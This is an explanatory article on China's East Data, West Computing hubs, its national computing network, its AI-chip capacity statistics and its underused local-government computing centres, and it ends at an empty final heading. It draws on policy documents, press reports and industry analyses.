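# China's national computing network and government-backed AI computing centres

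## The 2022 East Data, West Computing project and who owns the machines

East Data, West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese government project to shift data-centre work from the east of the country, where most users live, to inland regions with cheaper power and cooler air. The government launched it on 17 February 2022, when it approved eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, places it after three engineering projects of the 2000s that carry water from south to north, and electricity and gas from west to east. The hubs are now the basis of a larger scheme, a national computing network that would let customers find, price and use computing capacity in any region, whoever owns it. The state planned this layout, but state companies own only part of the capacity, and the largest user is ByteDance, a private company.

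### Compute, AI chips and delay

Compute, or computing power, is the capacity to carry out calculations. Chinese officials measure it in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, and a PFLOPS is a thousandth of that. The glossary to the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), equates one EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops.

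An ordinary processor handles varied instructions, a few at a time. AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, as neural networks require. Chinese policy documents call a data centre built around such chips an intelligent computing centre and its output intelligent compute.

These chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running the chips for weeks or months over a large body of data to adjust the model's internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, says in its *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large general model takes a cluster of some 10,000 chips with capacity on the scale of an EFLOPS. It says inference and the training of small models can run in centres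 with a few hundred PFLOPS.

Latency is the delay that a network adds to a job. Chips in a training cluster have to be close together because they constantly exchange results, but the cluster can be far from the engineers who use it, since they wait weeks for the outcome anyway. Automated stock trading needs much faster responses. The project depends on sorting work by how much latency it can tolerate.

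### From the 2021 hub plan to the 60% target

Hanso traces the idea to a March 2020 document of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, and to a pilot that September in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. An implementation plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, set out the design in May 2021. Its basic principles include an instruction to "avoid a headlong rush and an imbalance between supply and demand" (避免一哄而上、供需失衡). The plan also required each cluster to set entry standards for size, energy saving and rack occupancy (the share of a data centre's racks in use) to prevent blind investment. Local governments rushed in anyway, and many of the resulting centres found too few customers.

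Under the plan, provinces draw up schemes for their hubs and submit them to the NDRC, MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and the National Energy Administration. A hub spanning several provinces or cities may in principle start with two clusters, and a hub within one province with one. One of Beijing's incentives is to help qualifying projects in a hub's clusters obtain an energy quota, the allowance a large data centre needs before it can draw power. Regions outside the hubs are meant to build at moderate scale for local customers.

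In February 2022 the authorities approved the full set, as China Daily reported in *National computing network to synergize east and west* (2022).

| Hub | Clusters | Role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serve heavy local demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Serve heavy local demand |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Serve heavy local demand |
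| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Serve heavy local demand |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Take work that can wait, from the whole country |

In October 2023 MIIT and five other bodies issued the action plan already mentioned, which set a national target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025. In December five agencies, including the NDRC and the new National Data Administration, called for the hubs to receive more than 60% of all new capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023).

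In *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an interview reposted by the Ewenki Autonomous Banner Government, an official of the National Data Administration explained the December plan. The official spoke of strengthening the layout as a "rigid constraint" (刚性约束) so that new capacity would gather in the hubs, but also described a division of labour in which government guides, the market operates and all of society takes part. These two descriptions are in tension, and the plan leaves much of the balance between them undecided.

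### Why the west, and which work can go there

One economic reason to put data centres in the west is the price of electricity. Inner Mongolia offers wind and solar power at about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about 307 million yuan at that price. Every extra 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the east would add 88 million yuan (about $13 million) a year.

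Cool air reduces the power a centre needs. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness, a centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. The national average was 1.42 in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Hanso reports that the project's 2022 rules require less than 1.25 in the east and less than 1.2 in the west. Going from 1.42 to 1.2 would save about 15% of the electricity. The two regional limits differ by only 4%, so by the government's own standards a well-built eastern centre needs little more electricity than a western one.

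How much electricity prices matter depends on what a data centre contains. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a critique that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in July 2026, Irene and Nick note that the NDRC justified the project by saying electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude construction and chips. Their colleague Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility over three years. On that estimate, doubling the price of power would raise the total by about 5%, which a company might well pay to stay near its engineers and customers. Planners chose the project's locations for storage and general computing centres, then filled them with AI chips. The NDRC's reasoning fits the original kind of centre better, because its equipment costs much less per watt.

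The 2021 plan divided the work by urgency. Back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup should go to the four remote hubs. Interactive services should run in clusters no more than 20 milliseconds (ms) from their users. The most urgent jobs, such as high-frequency trading and connected cars, should run in smaller centres inside cities, within 10 ms. The 2021 plan counted AI inference as an interactive service, but by the time of the December 2023 plan, the National Data Administration official was listing it with training among the jobs that tolerate delay and can move west.

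*China's intelligent computing expected to top 90% of total computing capacity* (Liu, 2026) reports a government research centre's forecast that inference will account for 85% of AI capacity by 2030. If inference had to stay near its users, the remote hubs could compete for only the remaining 15%.

Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre per millisecond, so a signal would take about 10 ms each way on a 2,000 km cable, roughly the length needed to link Shanghai and Ningxia. The 2021 limit of 20 ms applies to one direction only, which leaves about 10 ms for routers, switches and detours.

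MIIT's 2023 plan added a stricter test for links between the hubs' clusters, under which delay should not exceed 1.5 times what light alone would need over the network distance. For 2,000 km, the limit is 15 ms one way. MIIT aimed for 80% of the measured links to pass by 2025. One reason links fail is that cables do not run straight. Hanso describes data from Qingyang travelling west to Lanzhou, then southeast to Xi'an, and then to the east coast.

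Xinhua reports a delay of at most 5 ms between Inner Mongolia and Beijing. The regional capital, Hohhot, is about 400 km from Beijing, a distance light in optical fibre covers in about 2 ms one way and 4 ms for the round trip, so the claim is plausible whether it refers to one-way or round-trip delay. Horinger, next to Hohhot, counts as "west" under the policy but can serve Beijing almost as a suburban site would. Companies in Shanghai or Shenzhen have no remote hub that close.

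Many eastern companies hesitate to move computing work west, and Irene and Nick cite a March 2026 report in *Communications Weekly*, a newspaper under MIIT, that attributes this to network delay. Delay does matter for trading or remote surgery, but an extra 20 or 40 ms is hard to notice when a chatbot takes several seconds to write an answer, so price seems the more likely obstacle there. According to Hanso, renting a private line at one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which is three-quarters of the total cost of some computing tasks. At that price, a customer may not save any money by using cheaper electricity in the west.

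### How much capacity China has

By the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity, some of it in 52 centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). That was 177% more than the 788 EFLOPS it had a year earlier. Liu gives 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September. MIIT wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, as China Daily reported in *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

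The 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS is not directly comparable with the 300 EFLOPS target for 2025, so it does not show that China beat the target seven times over. The target covered all compute, including general-purpose servers and supercomputers, and AI was to supply only 35% of it, or 105 EFLOPS. The precision also differs. Hanso identifies the target as FP32, meaning that the computer stores each number in 32 bits, while Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* gives the 2026 figure in FP16, which uses 16. AI work can use the less precise numbers, and chips process them much faster. Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, is rated at 19.5 trillion calculations per second in FP32 and 312 trillion in FP16, sixteen times as many. The ratio varies from chip to chip, so no single factor converts one national total into the other.

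MIIT counted 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of 2024, out of 280 in all, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Six months later it counted 788. Most of that increase must come from the change of unit. On the old measure, China ended 2024 20 EFLOPS short of the 300 target, with a year left to reach it. That is respectable progress, but far from a sevenfold overshoot.

Even totals in the same unit disagree. MIIT counted 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 for the same date, about 10% more, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That official put the eight hubs' share at nearly 90%. A month earlier, a deputy director of the National Data Administration had also given 2,400 but put the hubs' share at "more than 80 percent", according to Xinhua's *Big data expo in China to showcase latest computing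 power, AI innovations* (2026). National Business Daily's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) reports that the administration counted 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July, with just over 85% in the hubs and three newer zones combined.

Different counting methods can produce much larger gaps than these. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) gives a 2023 total of 230 EFLOPS based on data-centre facilities and 435 EFLOPS based on computing devices. All these totals are rated capacity, which is what the machines could do at full speed, whether or not anyone is using them.

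The figures are rough, but the hubs very probably met the 60% target, at least for AI capacity. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, report that the hubs held more than 80% of AI capacity by the end of March 2026. The national total was 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, and Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives 1,590 for that December, so at least half of the March total was new. Less than 20% of the March total was outside the hubs. Even if all of that was new, it made up less than 40% of the additions, so the hubs must have taken more than 60%.

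Planners asked for computing to be concentrated in hubs, though, and half of the hubs are not remote. This is Irene and Nick's main argument. They cite CAICT data on where China's chips are, in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu rank highest and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are the only western regions in the top ten. They conclude that most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. "Fake" is too strong a word for this, because the 2021 plan openly placed hubs around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. But their evidence shows that the hubs' 80% share doesn't measure how much computing has moved west.

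### Four meanings of "state-led"

China's computing build-out is certainly state-led in its planning. Central agencies chose the hubs, set the targets and can ease or withhold energy quotas. The state's roles in funding, owning and operating the facilities are each more mixed.

By June 2024 direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan and had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan in total, according to figures from the head of the National Data Administration that Hanso cites. Central budget funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for part of the national data infrastructure. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and state banks have also invested. Xinhua counts 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment above 200 billion yuan. The split between state and private money is hard to measure because of the terms officials use. MIIT's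 2023 plan calls for more "social capital" (社会资本), which the translator of the English edition explains is any money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and state-run banks.

The best evidence on ownership is a building-by-building count that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in September 2026. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities of over 60 companies and found more than 24 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, less than half the American total. They measured electrical capacity, which avoids the problem with precision, and they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. By their count, the centrally owned state telecoms carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) own a third of national capacity. These carriers held most of the market in the 2010s.

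The state as a whole owns at least a third of data centres, because cities, counties and provinces also own computing centres through their own companies. The carriers' share may rise, as China Daily reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have a contracted scale of more than 7 GW, though not all of that is necessarily finished. The count covers data centres of every kind, so the carriers' share of AI chips could be higher or lower than their share of data centres.

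The owner of a data centre often does not run the computers inside it. In the wholesale business, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant typically installs its own servers. A hall that belongs to China Telecom can therefore be full of chips that a private company bought and controls. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, occupies roughly a fifth of China's finished capacity, or about 5 GW. ByteDance rents nearly all of this space, some of it from private landlords. GDS and VNET, the two private landlords listed in the United States, took barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and September 2026, and other owners took the rest. ByteDance's fifth can overlap with the carriers' third, because the first share is counted by tenant and the second by landlord.

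## Local-government computing centres and how much of their capacity is used

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* (Saige Dadao 赛格大道, 2026). Local governments built many of them through local state platforms, companies that a province, city or county owns and uses to build infrastructure. These platforms hold much of the country's idle AI capacity, while leading AI companies cannot get enough chips.

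### Why local governments built

Saige Dadao, an online commentary account, argues that higher authorities judge local officials by the money invested, the racks installed, the nominal PFLOPS and progress against the plan. Companies that rent compute, it says, care instead about the hourly price of a chip, whether a cluster can run for weeks without failing, and the cost of each answer from a model. An official can therefore be judged successful before the centre has any customers.

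Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient in computing, but progress towards that goal is harder to show in an annual report than a new centre's budget and rack count. According to Saige Dadao, local governments treated a goal about capability as a goal about construction, and halls are empty because officials followed instructions too literally. This is an interpretation, and Saige Dadao offers no data on which officials won promotion, but it is consistent with construction having spread down to county level. Governments and companies put out 458 tenders for AI computing projects in 2024, and Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

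Local governments also had a financial reason to build computing centres. Xinzhi Guanchasuo (心智观察所, 2026), in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, points out that a computing centre goes onto a local platform's balance sheet as an asset. The platform can use it to obtain policy funds and bank credit, and the city can show it to companies it hopes to attract. A platform can therefore gain from building a centre that earns little, at least until the loans fall due, and many of these platforms were already deep in debt.

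A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tend to build without considering real demand, because they assume government bodies and state-owned firms will buy the capacity.

### Spending, subsidies and vouchers

In a July 2025 report carried by Malay Mail, Reuters found from government procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from just over 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investment in 2025 had reached 12.4 billion yuan by the time of the review, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west. More than 100 projects fell through in the 18 months before the review, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

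Reuters took the cancellations as a sign that local governments were worried about returns. That may be right, but cancellations would probably have risen anyway because spending was growing too. Cancellations per year rose about sixfold, while annual spending rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024.

Procurement documents also show only part of the boom. Keji Sishao (科技四少, 2026), in *警惕算力泡沫*, puts total investment in 128 AI computing projects at more than 430 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2025. A total that large probably includes private money and spending spread over several years.

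Local governments also offer several kinds of subsidy. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity, as Zhang and Xu (2026) report. It also set up a 2 billion yuan industrial fund, with power and computing infrastructure as priorities, and had paid out 1.085 billion yuan of it by June 2026.

Some cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a user's bill. If a voucher covers 30% of a 1 million yuan bill, the city pays 300,000 yuan and the customer pays 700,000. The city pays only if customers use a centre, whereas a construction grant goes to the builder either way. *Economic Daily*, a central state newspaper, recommends vouchers in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) because they let users decide which centres receive the money. However, a lower price is little help to customers whose software will not run on a centre's chips.

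An underused centre is still expensive to run. Xinzhi Guanchasuo cites a case from the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* in which a centre with about 1,000 chips in a western city cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Less than half of its rack space was in use, and the installed servers ran at under 30%. If all 1,000 chips worked around the clock, each hour of chip time would cost about 3.4 yuan. If they worked only 15% of the time (half of 30%), each working hour would cost nearly 23 yuan.

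### Three measures of use

Nationally, 71.4% of racks were occupied at the end of June 2026, according to MIIT figures reported by CCTV News. The figure covers all computing facilities, including those for storage and ordinary servers, and counts racks as occupied even when their machines are idle.

Card-hour utilisation is the share of the AI-chip hours supplied that were used. The name comes from the cards on which AI chips are usually mounted. Saige Dadao reports CAICT figures for 2025 of about 1.4 billion card-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied, or 36.8%.

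Chip utilisation is the share of the chips' capacity that is used. The AI research institute of Inspur, a large server maker, puts the average at about 30%, and Saige Dadao also reports this figure.

All three figures could be true of a single centre. A centre might have 100 racks, 71 of which hold servers with a total of 1,000 AI chips. Its rack occupancy is 71%. Over a year the chips can supply 8.76 million card-hours, and customers use 3.22 million, so card-hour utilisation is 36.8%. During those hours the chips often wait for data or for one another, and they complete only 30% of the calculations they could. The centre therefore delivers about 11% of its chips' theoretical output.

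The 11% estimate assumes that chip utilisation excludes the hours when chips are idle, but some people in the industry include those hours. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, told a 2026 conference in Shanghai that Chinese AI centres use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average. According to Keji Sishao, Zhang got this figure by multiplying how fast the chips run (0.6) by how fully the centre loads them (0.5). That 30% already accounts for idle time, so multiplying it by card-hour utilisation would count idle time twice. It is unclear from press accounts which method Inspur used for its 30% figure.

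No large cluster gets near 100% chip utilisation, so 30% is better than it sounds. CAICT's 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure says that 40–50% is a good result when training a model, and that some operators have passed 50% under particular conditions. If 45% is a realistic maximum for training, a centre at 30% is getting two-thirds of what it could. Keji Sishao's conclusion that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on compute is wasted compares 30% with full utilisation instead.

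The count behind the 36.8% must leave out most of China's AI chips, though Guo Jin of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026), and *Economic Daily* both treat the figure as the national rate. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply the 3.8 billion card-hours counted, but CAICT's 2025 report cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that China's market for such chips was more than 2.7 million in 2024 alone. The count probably omits the clusters that ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies run for their own use, since those companies do not offer that time to anyone else. These clusters are likely to be among the busiest, so the true national rate is probably higher than 36.8%.

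In July 2025, four Reuters sources put utilisation at around 20–30%, but Reuters did not specify how utilisation was measured.

### The claim that 80% stands unused

The most quoted figure for idle computing capacity in China is 80%. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported, citing the Chinese outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. According to Xinzhi Guanchasuo, a 2026 JPMorgan report, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, mentioned an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres might be idle. If the second claim comes from the first, it extended a figure for new capacity to all data centres.

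Xinzhi Guanchasuo objects that JPMorgan's version of the claim combines ordinary server hosting, cloud computing, supercomputers and AI centres, whose rates of use differ widely. If "idle" means empty, MIIT's figure of 71.4% rack occupancy contradicts the claim. The claim is more accurate for the weaker local AI centres, where Keji Sishao puts utilisation at 20–30%.

Everlyn and colleagues counted China's data centres building by building. They also found high vacancy, but they call it a lazy assumption that the centres are empty. The variation in vacancy matters more here than the average.

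### Which operators are busy

Guo divides the market among four types of operator.

| Operator | Market share | Business in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State carriers | 28% | Profitable overall |
| Public cloud companies, such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud | 25% | Moving from loss to profit |
| Independent computing providers | 22% | Leading projects let 70–80% of capacity in advance; many small ones lose money |
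| Local state platforms | About 25% (the remainder) | Hold most of the idle capacity, together with small and traditional centres |

According to Guo's figures, China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130% in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's AI computing business grew 95%. *Economic Daily* reports that the largest internet companies' own clusters are running at full load. However, a 2025 report by CAICT, a state think tank with little reason to embarrass local governments, says that use varies widely and singles out centres led by local governments and state platforms as needing to deliver more.

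Guo does not say whether the shares measure revenue or capacity. If they measure revenue, local platforms own more than a quarter of the chips, because idle chips generate no revenue.

A centre can be profitable even when its chips are little used. Guo reports that clusters of more than 10,000 chips generally fill over 70% of their racks, but their server utilisation is only 25–40%. These clusters have long-term contracts, and customers who reserve chips normally pay for them even when they sit idle. Most state-owned and western centres with a few thousand chips do no worse, at 25–45%. The best mid-sized centres, which handle both training and inference, reach 60–85%.

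Leading AI companies, meanwhile, are short of chips. *模型越大算力越紧* (Lü, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot on 19 July 2026 because demand for its K3 model had used nearly all of its clusters' capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that almost no cards in Alibaba Cloud's servers were idle. Wu had an interest in saying so, but Moonshot's decision to turn away paying customers is stronger evidence of a shortage.

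The supply of advanced Chinese chips is one bottleneck. Saige Dadao estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced production line, against demand of at least 4.2 million for domestic chips, a shortfall of nearly 40%. Some large companies instead rent capacity in South-East Asia, where they can use more powerful foreign chips.

At a conference in November 2026, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said "the real problem" was that computing power was in surplus and in shortage at the same time. Zheng, quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), pointed to mismatches in chip type, location and time. Centres are stretched at peak hours and idle at night, and few charge less for off-peak use.

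### Why the chips stand idle

Critics of data centres in western China usually blame distance for their low use. Guo's regional figures partly support this. The west has 32.6% of AI capacity but only 11% of demand, while the east has 55.9% of capacity and 74% of demand. Guo adds that delays from some regions to Shanghai reach 100 ms, too long for the most urgent jobs.

But distance cannot account for most of the idle time. If customers used 36.8% of all card-hours, as in CAICT's count, and no work crossed regional borders, western centres would run at about 12% and eastern ones at about 49%. Even in this extreme case, about half of the chip time in the east would go unused, despite being close to customers. Some inland cities, including Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, Qingyang and Zhongwei, have also drawn companies such as DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Saige Dadao. Ulanqab has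 cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing, but the other two are much farther from the coast.

The brand of chip explains more of the difference in use. Guo finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most centres with lesser-known brands are idle. Much of this is due to software. Engineers have spent years building tools around CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and a company that switches to another brand has to adapt its models and retrain its staff. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists the cost of rewriting code for a different maker's chips among the industry's main problems. Someone at Zhipu, a leading model developer, told Lü that engineers often have to repeat this work for every brand of Chinese chip.

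Software makes a large difference even on good hardware. According to CAICT's 2025 report, China Telecom's Guangdong branch tuned a large DeepSeek model for a cluster of Huawei chips and got 2.5 to 4.3 times as much output from each chip. A city that buys a cheaper brand and has no engineers to do this tuning may own a lot of computing capacity that nobody wants to rent. Resale values appear to differ in the same way. Keji Sishao warns that AI equipment may lose its value within two years, but Guo reports that some high-end chips are still worth 70% of their original price after five.

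Demand has also moved from training to inference. Many local governments planned their centres in 2023 and 2024, when training large models looked like the main business. Xinzhi Guanchasuo argues that most companies have since realised they only need to adapt and run existing models. The timing is uncertain. CAICT's 2026 report says training still accounts for more than 70% of demand, but a footnote cites an IDC forecast that inference would make up 72.6% of China's AI capacity by 2025. Guo's figure of 25% for training is close to IDC's.

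In principle, this shift should have helped local centres, because inference does not need the huge training clusters that few cities can afford. But inference customers want a service that works as soon as they connect, and many local centres offer only bare machines.

That points to a lack of operating skill. Guo compares the local approach to property development, in which the developer builds the hall and then waits for tenants. *Economic Daily* describes a project where the staff did not know the underlying software libraries and utilisation stayed low for a long time. After the chip supplier sent its engineers to work on site, utilisation rose above 80%. The chips and the location had not changed, so most of the gain must have come from better operation.

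A few local centres have been heavily used. According to CAICT's 2025 report, a centre in Ningbo, on the east coast, has averaged over 80% use since it opened in January 2023. Another, in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei province, filled more than 80% of its capacity within three months of adding DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose both as success stories and does not define its measure of use for either. Still, Lichuan is small, inland and far from any big technology company, so none of these handicaps necessarily leaves a centre empty.

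## Central controls and the national network meant to share idle capacity

In response to idle computing centres, Beijing has made new centres harder to approve and is building a network through which existing ones can sell their spare chip time.

### Limits on new building

In July 2024 central agencies issued a plan, mainly about saving energy, that required at least 60% of data-centre racks nationwide to be in use by the end of 2025 (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, 2024). A city was "in principle" not to plan any new cluster or large data centre if overall rack occupancy was below 50% in its data centres that had been open for a year or more.

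China probably met the national target, since rack occupancy was 71.4% in June 2026. But occupied racks can hold idle machines, so a city could meet the city rule even if many of its chips were unused. That rule also covered only clusters and large projects, so it excluded centres with about 1,000 chips, like many that local governments built.

A year later, in a speech to a national conference on cities on 14 July 2025, Xi Jinping criticised provinces for all choosing the same industries. He named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The *People's Daily* put the remark on its front page on 17 July, according to *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today. State media seldom print such blunt comments from Xi. *Qiushi*, the Communist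 Party's main journal, published the speech in January 2026. In the translation in Sinocism's *Qiushi 《求是》 2026/02* (2026), Xi tells cities to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition".

The NDRC was already reviewing the sector when Xi spoke. According to the Reuters report in Malay Mail, the review tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that the NDRC was also setting thresholds for new projects, such as a signed agreement to buy the computing power and a minimum utilisation rate. These conditions test demand more directly than rack occupancy does. Reuters could not learn what levels the NDRC had set.

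Local governments were still announcing large projects a year later. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a 100 billion yuan computing park planned for a barren island in Shatian, a town in Guangdong province. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan centre, with 15 EFLOPS of capacity. A ban on small projects does not affect either. The central plan encourages data centres in the Yangtze River Delta cluster, which includes Jiashan, but Shatian is outside Shaoguan, the only cluster in its hub.

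### How a centre would sell its spare chips

MIIT's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), covers "public computing power" (公共算力). The term appears to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers, which would exclude the clusters that ByteDance and Alibaba keep for themselves. MIIT aimed to establish common standards, identifiers and rules by 2026, and to connect the public capacity of the leading computing companies by the same year. It aims to connect nearly all public capacity in the country by 2028.

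A separate construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes the network's nodes, which are the platforms where buyers and sellers meet. One national node keeps the central register. Regional nodes each serve one area, and industry nodes each serve one sector and connect to the regional ones. Companies build the marketplaces under the guidance of local officials, while local telecoms regulators build the systems that issue identifiers and monitor the regional nodes.

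Suppose a centre in Ningxia has 400 idle chips, and a carmaker in Shanghai needs 200 chips for ten hours. Under the two plans, a sale would go roughly like this:

1. The centre registers with its regional node and receives a unique identifier, a code that records its owner, industry, location, and the type and specification of its computers. The national node files a copy.
2. The centre connects its systems to the node through a standard interface, so that the node can see which chips are free. It offers them at a price per card-hour.
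3. The carmaker submits its requirements. The node searches for suitable chips and a network route to them.
4. A licensed reseller, such as a cloud company or a telecoms carrier, sends the job to Ningxia and is responsible for getting it done.
5. The platform meters 2,000 card-hours. At an illustrative price of 5 yuan each, the carmaker pays 10,000 yuan.

If such sales raised use of the western centre described earlier from 15% to 50%, the cost of each working chip-hour would fall from nearly 23 yuan to about 7.

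Payment is the least developed step. MIIT's plan calls for rules on metering, pricing and trading, but the construction plan's workflow goes from matching to monitoring without specifying how the seller, the reseller and the network provider divide the money. The construction plan also allows a node's operator to act as a reseller, so an operator could run the market while competing in it and would have a reason to favour its own offers.

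### Which jobs can move

Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told CCTV News in September 2026 that western hubs should concentrate on long training runs and eastern cities on inference that needs a fast response. Delay matters less for an overnight training run than for a live chatbot, though it is only part of the reason for this division.

A company in Shanghai could send its data to Ningxia in the afternoon, train a model there overnight and collect the result in the morning. The job can start whenever chips become free. If something interrupts it, engineers can restart it from the last saved copy.

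A chatbot has to answer within seconds at any hour. It could run in Ningxia, since few users would notice the extra delay, but its operator has to keep the model loaded on the chips all day and needs the most capacity when other chatbots are busy too. The operator would do better to rent a cluster in western China for a year than to buy idle hours on other people's clusters.

A job that can move west may therefore still be unable to use idle time. Inference accounts for a growing share of demand, and much of it must run in real time, so the market for spare hours may be smaller than the amount of idle capacity suggests. But some inference jobs can wait, such as sorting a million documents by the end of the week.

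### Differing chips, slow transfers and unsettled prices

Moving the data can take longer than the computing. One terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second line, so the overnight job would fail if it needed ten terabytes, which would take 22 hours. A faster line solves this but adds to an already high cost. Remote centres suit jobs that do a lot of calculation on relatively little data.

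Network delays have fallen. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesperson, said in June 2026 that delays between the eight hubs, and from every province to the hubs, were below 20 milliseconds, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). A year earlier, a project manager had told Reuters that many facilities, especially in the remote west, still missed the 20-millisecond target. Both accounts could be accurate even for the same date, because the official figure covers main routes, while a customer's data also has to cross local networks at each end.

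Differences between chips are harder to overcome, because engineers have to adapt software to each brand. MIIT's plan also includes training single models across clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different makes. In the usual training method, the chips have to wait for the slowest one at each step, so engineers must divide the work carefully or lose much of the benefit of the faster chips.

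Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer at CAICT, was optimistic about this problem at a Beijing conference in June 2025. According to Malay Mail, Chen said users need not worry about the underlying chips. They would state how much computing power and network capacity they need, and a national cloud service would handle the rest.

That is realistic for a customer who wants answers from a finished model. The operator adapts the model to its chips once, and thousands of customers can then use it without knowing which chips it runs on. It is much less realistic for a company that wants to train its own model with its own code, because someone still has to adapt that code to the chips.

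Differences between chips also make it hard to set prices. An hour on a fast chip with good software may be worth several hours on a slow one, so owners cannot simply swap card-hours or charge one national price for them. CCTV's *又一万亿级投资周期开启* (2026) compares the computing network to a national power grid, but card-hours are not interchangeable the way kilowatt-hours are. In June 2026, Li said that both the technology and the mechanisms for monitoring and dispatching computing power still needed a breakthrough. Zhu was still calling for pricing and metering standards in September.

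Governments can avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance who will use a centre. The July 2024 plan encouraged eastern and western regions to pair up, including through "computing enclaves" (算力飞地), where one region uses capacity located in another. Chongqing is trying a similar arrangement with Xinjiang, set out in *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). It backs companies that help build computing bases in Xinjiang and plans a high-speed link to bring the capacity to Chongqing. The city aims to raise the AI capacity it can dispatch from 30 EFLOPS in 2025 to 100 in 2027, and the number of connected platforms from three to eight.

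### Whether connection has raised use

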